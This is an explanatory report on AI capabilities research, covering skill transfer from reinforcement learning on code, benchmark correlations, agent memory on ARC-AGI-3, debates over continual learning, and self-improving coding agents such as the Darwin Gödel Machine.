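Even if code is only a way of acting, practice at it might improve a model's general reasoning. The early evidence came from pre-training. In 2024, *To Code, or Not To Code?* by Aryabumi and colleagues found that adding code to a model's training text improved its scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, according to Ivanov and colleagues. The gain is relative, so a score of 50 would rise to about 54 at most. Companies have long included code in pre-training, and the open question is what reinforcement learning on code adds.

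To test whether skill carries over between areas, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a different area: mathematics, code, or questions that require knowledge of other subjects. The copy trained on code improved at code but got significantly worse on medical, legal and financial questions and at checking facts against tables. None of the three copies improved significantly on the tasks outside its own area, taken together.

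The researchers also compared 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-based questions. Results varied widely between models. Outside its training area, one model lost 28 points and another gained 24.

These results are evidence against broad transfer, at least in models of this size. Most of the 18 had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 32 billion. Some of the tests could also miss an improvement in reasoning. Answering a medical question usually takes medical knowledge, which a model is unlikely to learn from programming exercises, so a model could reason better and still fail because it lacks a fact.

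Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used tests that depend less on facts. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six areas at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training came from another area. They improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" mainly when trained on examples from the same area. Simulation largely meant predicting a piece of code's output without running it, so practice at writing programs did little to improve the models' ability to predict what programs do.

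Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning brings out knowledge a model already has, and that pre-training had supplied plenty of mathematics, code and science but less of other subjects. Skill seems to carry over better from code to mathematics. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practice at predicting program output raised a model's average mathematics score by up to 5.3 points.

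The same training can also help one model and harm another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,000 programming problems. One version had already learned to follow instructions, and its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 69.0% to 72.0%. The other came straight from pre-training, and its score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%. The grading software could not always find this version's answers because their format had become inconsistent, so some of the drop may not reflect a loss of mathematical ability.

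### Is there anything special about code?

Code may be a weaker source of transfer than mathematics. In controlled runs by Hu and colleagues, training on mathematics helped with code more consistently than training on code helped with mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found mathematics to be the strongest source. Training on it raised the result for general reasoning by 25.9 points, the largest gain between any two areas. These figures are calculated guaranteed minimums, and test scores could show a different pattern.

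The training method matters too. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, either with reinforcement learning or by having it imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a coding benchmark from 29.7% to 40.6% and barely changed its score for following instructions, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Imitation lowered the coding score to below 24% and the instruction-following score to about 42%. So a skill may fail to transfer because of the training method as well as the training material.

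In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from a 4-billion-parameter model and ran reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts at a time, none of which involved code. For mathematics and questions from the web, a program checked the final answer. For open-ended chat, a reward model gave the score. This is a second neural network that has learned from human preferences which answers people like.

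| Training | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Open-ended conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Web questions, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

All three kinds of training raised the code score by about 24 to 26 points, although the mathematics and web prompts included almost no programming. Training on chat improved performance in mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. The trained models made fewer reasoning errors on the mathematics problems, so better formatting does not explain this improvement.

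So a researcher who trains a model on code and sees its mathematics improve cannot yet attribute the improvement to code, because training on chat might have done the same. The researcher would need to compare the model with a copy trained the same amount on something else. The last column is also evidence against relying on checkable rewards alone, since they improved conversation much less than the reward model did. Yin and colleagues did not train on code, so applying this to programming is an extrapolation, though code is usually scored in the same pass-or-fail way.

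Code might help indirectly, by improving the reward models that score work no program can check. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code. It scored 83.0% at judging chat answers and 79.9% on mathematics, while a general-purpose reward model scored 80.6% and 75.0%. But another reward model for code scored only 66.7% on chat and 65.3% on mathematics, so training on code does not reliably produce a reward model that works well in other areas.

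### Agents that work for longer

Most of these experiments used small models and short problems. Large agents that work on a task for hours might learn something different, such as the habit of checking their work.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of required checks that the agent's work passed, so passing 3 out of 12 earned 0.25. If the agent broke anything that had worked before, the reward was zero. Partial credit separates better attempts from worse ones even when none passes every check. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task and each has a 5% chance of passing every check, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A pass-or-fail reward would then give all eight the same score, so the training couldn't favor the better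 attempts.

The model improved on all six benchmarks the researchers tried. It went from 31.0% to 43.4% on adding features to existing software, and from 1 to 5 out of 20 on building complete systems, which can take an agent many hours. Before training, most of its failures had been near misses in which, for instance, it forgot a requirement or tested only the cases its program already handled. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the newly solved tasks the researchers examined. They conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work".

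This habit would be useful in almost any job, including reconciling spreadsheets. But all six benchmarks tested the model on programming or on work done through typed commands. On the broadest, which included tasks from science, hardware and media, its score rose from 1.4% to 12.1%. All six checked the results automatically, so none included a task where a person would have to judge the result.

The earlier study by Mehta and colleagues, with the model that misread the formulas, tested whether skill carries over from office work to code. They trained that model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and websites, with no software engineering. Its score on a benchmark of real programming problems rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and it ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. Working habits therefore seem to carry over between office work and code, though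 this was a single training run. The model had also begun by imitating 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up these habits from it. Both studies come from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies and so benefits if such data proves widely useful.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from training an open model in stages. One stage, of about 4,000 software and command-line tasks, raised the score on short programming problems by 2.3 points, but the scores for following instructions and competition mathematics fell by 0.5 and 0.2. The model already scored 96% and 88% on those last two tests, so it had little room to improve. The stage at least did no serious harm, unlike the code training that Hu and colleagues gave their small model.

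### Why scores rise together

Models that do well at coding tend to do well at other tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores.

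The correlations do not show that a general ability exists or that training on code increases it. A company might release a new model every year, each trained with more computing power, more code and more legal documents than the last. If the models scored 30, 50 and 70 on a coding test and 40, 60 and 80 on a law test, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even if the legal documents had produced all of the improvement on the law test and the code had contributed nothing.

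*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains why this problem is worse for models than for people. Psychologists can test a sample of people who grew up separately, but developers design each model to beat earlier ones, often on the same benchmarks. They also train most models on overlapping text from the internet. In the paper's data, one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. The drop in the main factor's share after reasoning models arrived is much less certain, because it is based on comparing eight models from one period with only four from another.

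Including models from a wide range of release dates raises the correlation between benchmarks, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tried to remove this effect by adjusting every benchmark for release date. The main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real fall. The remaining share could also reflect differences in size or training data between models of the same age.

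Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world.

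A second, weaker pattern in the scores is that Anthropic's models from 2024 and 2025 did relatively well on tasks for agents and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The essay takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally good at everything else. But the pattern was barely statistically significant, and it reflects one company's priorities at one time.

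A better test would be to give models an unusual task that none of them had been trained on, and see whether the models with the best overall scores also did best on it. As Epoch AI points out, outsiders cannot easily choose such a task because they do not know what the models' training included.

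## Memory within a task and between tasks

An agent that meets a task unlike anything in its training has to learn as it works. Its model's parameters, or weights, normally stay the same during the task, so the agent has to store what it learns outside the model, as text or files that the harness can feed back in. This helps explain why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in the ten-ability test.

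### Where an agent can keep what it learns

In the example of the shop with two spreadsheets of March orders, the accountant might tell the agent that the shop counts a sale when the money arrives. The agent needs this rule for the rest of the session and again next month.

At first the rule is in the context window, word for word, along with the rest of the conversation. The agent doesn't have to look for it, because the model can draw on the whole window every time it produces a token. This gets expensive as the conversation grows, because the harness sends the history again with each request. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains 100,000 tokens, and all hundred together contain about 5 million. AI companies reduce this cost by saving earlier results and reusing them, but the saved results take up memory on expensive chips. The window also has a size limit, and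 its contents are lost when the session ends unless the agent or the harness has saved them.

When the context window fills up, the harness can delete the oldest messages, which is called truncation. This takes little compute, but it removes messages by age, regardless of what they contain. If the accountant gave her rule in the first five minutes, it would be among the first things deleted.

Compaction is more selective. A model summarises the record, and the harness replaces the record with the summary. The summary is in the window, so the agent still doesn't have to look anything up, but it can no longer recall what the summary left out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Long tasks need many compactions, so small losses add up. If each compaction had a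 90% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

An agent can also keep the record short from the start. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness by the company Symbolica AI in which one agent makes the overall plan but never acts in the game itself. It gives that work to other agents, which send back short summaries, so the details of play never enter the planner's context window.

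Notes and files outlast a session. The agent could save the accountant's rule in a text file, which takes a few dozen tokens, and the shop's owner could open the file and correct it. The agent only benefits if it reads the file next month or the harness loads it automatically. It also has to guess what will matter later, and it may record a mistake as fact and keep relying on it. If the owner has a second shop that counts sales when customers order, a note that doesn't name the shop will lead to wrong accounts there.

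With a searchable store, the agent doesn't have to choose in advance what to keep. The harness saves everything in a log, and the agent looks up what it needs, either by writing code that searches for a word such as "refund" or by using software that finds passages with a similar meaning. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that on ARC-AGI-3, agents that searched an external log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores. But an agent may not know what to search for. One that starts a new session in April, for example, has no reason to look for a rule about the timing of sales unless it suspects that one exists. To reduce this problem, some stores rank their entries. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a store in which agents rate the importance of each entry and retrieval favours those with high ratings.

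The last place to store the rule is the model's weights. If the shop's owner had hundreds of correct monthly accounts, a developer could train the model on them until it applied the rule without having to read it. Weights take up no room in the context window, and they can store things that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of style. But training needs computing power and either examples or a reward, and someone must then store and run a separate version of the model for this shop. Nobody can check the rule by reading the weights, or delete it cleanly. Training can also damage other abilities. One small model got worse at medical and legal questions after it was trained on code.

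### The same model with more and less memory

The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show most clearly how much memory matters within a single task. An agent that forgets the rules it worked out on one level must rediscover them on the next. The games also fill a context window quickly. Each board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, a 175,000-token window holds about 42 boards.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games when it came out in the summer of 2026, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. The model reasoned in private text before each move, but the harness then discarded this reasoning and kept only the move and a brief note. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.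 The model therefore had to keep reinterpreting the game with no record of why it had made its earlier moves, and sometimes no record of the moves themselves.

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the model's reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next and replacing truncation with compaction. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

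The benchmark squares the ratio of human moves to the AI's moves, so an agent could triple its score by finishing the same levels with 42% fewer moves. OpenAI does not give separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction, so retained reasoning may account for nearly all of the improvement, or compaction may matter just as much.

ARC Prize made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra in September. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the other harness, a provider adapter, the model provider's servers also compact long conversations and preserve the model's earlier reasoning in a form the testers cannot read. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

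| Reasoning effort | Score, chosen notes only | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, chosen notes only | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At the same level, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high and 60 at medium. The model did about equally well at every level when its reasoning was preserved, but with notes alone it did much better when it reasoned more, perhaps because extra reasoning let it reconstruct what it had lost. At medium effort, the runs with notes alone also cost two and a half times as much, since the model needed more moves and therefore more calls.

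Notes may be a poor form of memory, but the models' training could also explain the result. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes this reasoning also puts them in conditions they were not trained for. A model trained to work from its own notes might write better ones and lose less information. The comparison cannot separate the effect of losing information from the effect of this lack of training. Outsiders also cannot check which parts of the preserved reasoning the model used, because they cannot read it.

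Newer models show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%. Which model is best at unfamiliar games therefore depends partly on what the harness lets each model remember.

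GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with the harness described by *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The harness included a memory system, but also instructions to build a model of each game's rules, which most agents wrote as code. The improvement could come from either the memory system or the instructions.

### Learning during play with frozen weights

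The annual ARC Prize competition gives agents no internet access during evaluation, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude, and winners must publish their code. Entrants therefore have to run an open model on limited hardware, where a long context window takes a lot of memory and compute.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a coding agent from the 2026 competition with a particularly clear division between what it knew beforehand and what it learned during play. The agent uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and runs on the software behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It tests each guess about a game's rules with a short series of moves, then records the outcome in its files, which contain confirmed rules, rejected guesses, and reusable scripts. When one context window ends, the agent uses these files to continue in the next.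 Recording rejected guesses saves moves because the agent is less likely to test them again.

The system never trained its weights on the test games, so everything it learned about a game was in its context window or its files. One submission switched to different weights after six of its nine hours on ARC-AGI-3, but those weights came from earlier reinforcement learning and contained nothing from the games it was playing.

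The model has 176 billion parameters, which would fill 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the ARC-AGI-3 entry had a single graphics card. To make it fit, Frieder removed some of the model's specialised subnetworks and stored the others at three bits per parameter. The system also moved part of the model's working record of the conversation from the graphics card to the computer's ordinary memory, and kept that record between commands so that the model didn't have to process the same text again.

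The best submissions scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, the older set of grid puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, separate agents wrote and tested programs that turned one grid into another, and another agent reviewed their answers. Frieder attributes the scores to many choices about design, training and efficiency, so it is unclear how much the files contributed. Still, the scores show that an open model can learn a good deal about an unfamiliar game without changing its weights.

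Both scores come from the public leaderboards, while ARC Prize bases the official results on private evaluations. Faisal reports that in the 4 December results, the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. Because the public and private leaderboards use different test games, Frieder's 75.56% does not mean that the system was better than the winner. On ARC-AGI-2, Chen won with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before, and Tufa Labs came second. Four teams passed 85%.

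The first prize for research papers went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose method gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. ARC Prize (2026) had given its earlier June milestone prize to a much simpler entry, The Duck by Tufa Labs, which deleted its oldest messages and kept only its instructions and recent history. The second- and third-place entries kept a running memory of their own reflections, but they also used a different model and could not write code during play, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. However, Tufa Labs attributed its gains to a better base model and to using images as well as text, and found that hand-made tools made the agent worse. A sophisticated memory may therefore help little until the model is good enough to use it.

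### Whether notes can replace learning on the job

In all these games, the agent has to remember something for minutes or hours. A new employee keeps learning for months, and Patel argues that this is the main thing language models lack. He estimates that he spent over a hundred hours trying to use them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated their work at about five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they improved by noticing what worked. When he co-wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions improved after about four paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

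Patel's best-known argument is an analogy with learning the saxophone. In it, a student gets one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who then has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks saving text for a model's next session is much the same. He expects it to work best in software engineering, where most of what matters is already text, and to be fragile elsewhere.

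The analogy is persuasive for skills that nobody can write down. But besides advice, an agent's files can include a program that does the job, a hundred edited transcripts to imitate, or a list of mistakes with their corrections, and a language model can use examples far more quickly than a beginner on the saxophone can learn to control her breath. How much office work resembles learning the saxophone is an empirical question. An agent can record a rule about when to count a sale in one sentence, but probably not a sense of which thirty seconds of an interview people will want to watch.

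Nathan Lambert, who compared coding harnesses in 2025, disagrees with Patel. The blog post *do we need models to be continuous learners?* links his reply to a comparison with a Boeing 747. An airliner flies without imitating a bird, and a system could similarly improve with experience without learning as a person does. If this is right, whether the whole system does better next month matters much more than whether the improvement is in its weights, its files or a larger context window. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would take a similar approach to testing memory, since they want to evaluate a model together with its tools.

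Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of Patel's case in a comment on the essay but thought that training could work much more like human learning than Patel allowed. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thought current models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree and said models were improving at both. He also suspected that ordinary training would already solve Patel's podcasting problems if a company offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

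In 2025 Greenblatt also thought that most useful tasks had some bottleneck other than the lack of lasting learning. His example was that agents could not yet match a human programmer who had three hours. Agents now complete tasks that take people about a week, so that bottleneck has eased considerably, and the lack of lasting learning may hold agents back in more jobs than it did then.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. In December 2025, he criticized AI companies for paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that training these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon teach themselves at work, and that AGI is not close if they won't. A third possibility is that training in advance teaches general habits that make later learning easier.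 GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games while its weights stayed fixed, so whatever made it a quick learner was already there when it started to play.

A more gradual path is also possible. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that companies could add a round of training on data from real work every week, and eventually every day. Customers might hardly notice that the model was not learning continuously.

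### Tests across separate tasks

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares stored programs, notes and weight updates on the same tasks. The tasks are grid puzzles from the first ARC benchmark, each with its own hidden rule. A system meets 25 of these rules over 200 rounds. Each rule comes up eight times, in bursts about thirty rounds apart. The grid is new each time, so a system can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

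A system can submit an answer and learn only whether it is right, or ask for a worked example. Each wrong answer and each example uses 1 point, up to eight of each, and failing a puzzle uses all 16. A system that asks for three examples, makes one mistake and then succeeds has used 4 points, or 25% of the maximum. After 200 rounds, the researchers freeze the system and test it on 100 new grids for the 25 familiar rules and, separately, on 100 puzzles with rules it has not seen.

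To isolate the effect of memory, they also run the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle. If the forgetful version uses U₀ of the budget on average and the remembering version uses U, the share that memory saves is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

If the forgetful version uses 50% and the other 40%, memory has saved 20%. A negative figure means that remembering made the system worse.

The researchers mainly tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

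| Model and what it kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, worked examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, one program per rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen, updated weights | 57% | 29% |
| GLM, worked examples | 44% | −2% |
| GLM, one program per rule | 81% | 5% |
| GLM, its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, notes with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |

The rows for worked examples describe the simplest system in the study, which stores the examples it has already paid for and shows them to the model again. This did better than letting an agent manage its own notes. With its own notes, GLM saved 12%, which is within the margin of error of zero, and Qwen saved −1%. GLM's savings rose to 74% when the researchers told it to write a program for each rule, check it, save it and reuse it. The same guidance raised Qwen's savings only to 3%. So the files could hold what the agent needed,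 but neither model used them well without instructions, and Qwen, the weaker model, could not do so even with them. Larger models may need less help.

Notes and stored programs saved little or nothing on puzzles with new rules, as one would expect, since a program for one puzzle does not solve another. Changing Qwen's weights saved 29%, plus or minus about 6 points. This supports Patel, because the model had become better at a kind of work, not just remembered particular jobs.

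The weight updates depended on a teacher model, GLM. For each situation Qwen reached while playing, GLM supplied the reply it would have given, and training adjusted a small set of added weights to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. GLM also had expert guidance that Qwen lacked, so part of the 29% may be skill that Qwen copied from a stronger model. To test whether GLM could pass on as much in writing, the researchers had it write Qwen's notes. Even when both models had the expert guidance, these notes saved 34% on familiar rules, less than storing the worked examples did.

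Training also helped more with new rules when two or four users, each with different puzzles, shared one system. Patel expects copies of an AI to do something similar on a much larger scale, learning different jobs and combining what they learn.

The benchmark makes recall easier than in most jobs because it labels each puzzle with the identity of its rule, so a system always knows which note or program applies. An agent in an office has to recognise for itself that a new request resembles an earlier one, and it may also have no teacher. Lenton and colleagues tried updating Qwen's weights by reinforcement learning and by training it on its own output, but neither worked.

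## Self-extension by writing tools and rewriting its own software

An agent that cannot usefully retrain its own model can still change the software around it. The agent with the shop's two spreadsheets could write a tool that turns "00417" and 417 into the same order number, and use it for the rest of the job. It could save the tool with a description so that the tool is easy to find next month. It could edit its harness to hold back every report until a program has checked that the differences add up. It could also change how it chooses such edits, for example by recording which earlier ones helped.

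Researchers have built systems that write their own tools or rewrite their own software. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), writes and revises its own tools while repairing software. Other systems save skills, rewrite their harness (the software around the model) or rewrite the procedure that produces the edits. Their scores usually go up, sometimes by a lot, but the improvement can come from a new ability or from better use of what the model could already do.

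### A library of saved skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built the best-known early skill library. Their agent, Voyager, plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. It used GPT-4 without changing the model's weights, and it repeated four steps:

1. GPT-4 looks at the agent's possessions, surroundings and past results, and proposes a task that is new but not too hard, such as crafting a stone shovel.
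2. The harness finds the five saved skills whose descriptions best match the task, and GPT-4 writes a program that can call them.
3. The game runs the program and returns any errors or messages, such as that the agent needs two more planks. GPT-4 then revises the program. After four failed rounds, the agent tries another task.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If so, the harness saves the program with a description.

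New skills can call older ones, so a short program can carry out a long series of actions. In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison.

To see how much the library contributed, the researchers put the agent in a new world with four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, and let it try each one three times. With the library, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without it, the agent succeeded in 11 and took 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mainly saved time. It did more for AutoGPT, an older agent that failed all 12 attempts without Voyager's skills and succeeded in 4 with them.

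These samples are small. Voyager also had an easier job than a human player because it read and controlled the game through a programming interface, without having to interpret the screen. Its library depended on GPT-4 to judge whether programs worked, so if GPT-4 wrongly approved one, the harness would save a faulty skill that later programs might call.

### Rewriting the harness

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this about changes to a real coding agent, since an extra testing tool, for example, might help one model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with an experiment, in which an agent edits its own code and the new version is tested.

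Their system starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. It keeps an archive of agents, and in each iteration it does the following:

- It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being the parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, so less explored agents also get a turn.
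- The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
- The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents take a longer test.
- If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first agent. These tasks are real problems from public software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. That was higher than the score of Aider, a coding agent whose developers had been testing it on Polyglot for over a year. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

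The system invented ways to view part of a file and replace a single passage, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. When the original agent made all the edits, instead of each new agent editing itself, progress soon levelled off. When the system kept only its latest version, a bad edit made later progress harder. The archive protects against this, and it also preserves weak agents that later prove useful. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

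Later systems changed how the search chooses parents and edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours agents whose descendants have done well. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the agent better evidence for each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt, which might have been a fluke. This system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

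They explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose an agent has L features, d of them faulty, and each task needs k features to work. The chance of solving a task is then about

P = ((L − d) / L)ᵏ

An agent with 20 features, 5 of them faulty, solves about 32% of tasks that need 4 features each. Repairing three of the faults raises this to 66%, so a few good edits can double the score. The hard part is finding the faults. After one failed task, any of the four features it needs could be faulty, but if a second task fails for the same reason, the fault must be among the features that both tasks need.

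| System | Model running the agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (SWE-bench), o3-mini (Polyglot) | 20.0% → 50.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% → 73.3% | 50.8% → 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% → 78.3% | 50.8% → 93.2% |

The last two rows are a fair comparison because both searches started with the same agent and were allowed 24 edits and 200 test attempts. The Mendel search took 40 hours on Polyglot and 96 on SWE-bench, using eight high-end graphics cards. It scored only 79.7% on Polyglot without the comparisons across tasks, and 74.6% without the comparisons between agents. However, these scores come from 60 tasks per benchmark and few repeat runs, and the lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is only three tasks. The Polyglot result is more reliable, since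 the agent did about as well on the full set of 225 tasks.

Other systems improve a single harness without keeping a family tree of agents. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model looks for patterns in its own failures and proposes small edits to the harness. The system accepts only edits that pass tests on both familiar and held-out tasks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a rise from 53% to 62% on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. A second, independent run reached only 58.6%, so part of the difference between such methods may be due to chance.

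### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's test logs into an instruction for the next edit, and the agent cannot change that procedure. The approach works for coding because editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the coding test should also get better at improving itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry would not help it do so.

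In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence on coding by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program and letting the system rewrite both. On Polyglot, it improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They then had it predict whether a conference accepted a research paper, and write the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

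| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each job | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The starting agent's scores of zero for predicting acceptance exaggerate the gain. It scored zero because it did not give its verdicts in the required format, so some of the early progress came from learning that format. The lead over the hand-adapted system is also not statistically significant. There is better evidence that the system adapted itself, work that people previously had to do for each new job.

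The researchers also tested whether a system can learn to improve things in general. They froze improvers that had evolved on papers and robots, then had each one develop an agent to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the agents' accuracy had risen from 0% to 63%, while the original improver made no progress. Transferring only the improver gave almost the same result, 62%, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 10%. The evolved improvers had written software to track scores across versions and a memory that recorded which changes had gone too far.

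This is the best evidence so far that skill at self-improvement can carry over to a different kind of work, though the score of zero again came from answers in the wrong format. The advantage also shrank with time. When the whole system kept evolving for 200 rounds, it reached 64% from the transferred start and 61% from scratch, a difference that could be chance. The model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout the main experiments.

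### Evolving programs against a score

An evolutionary search can also improve a program that solves an outside problem, rather than the agent itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each candidate. Language models write altered versions of some of the better candidates, the evaluator scores these, and the next round builds on the best ones.

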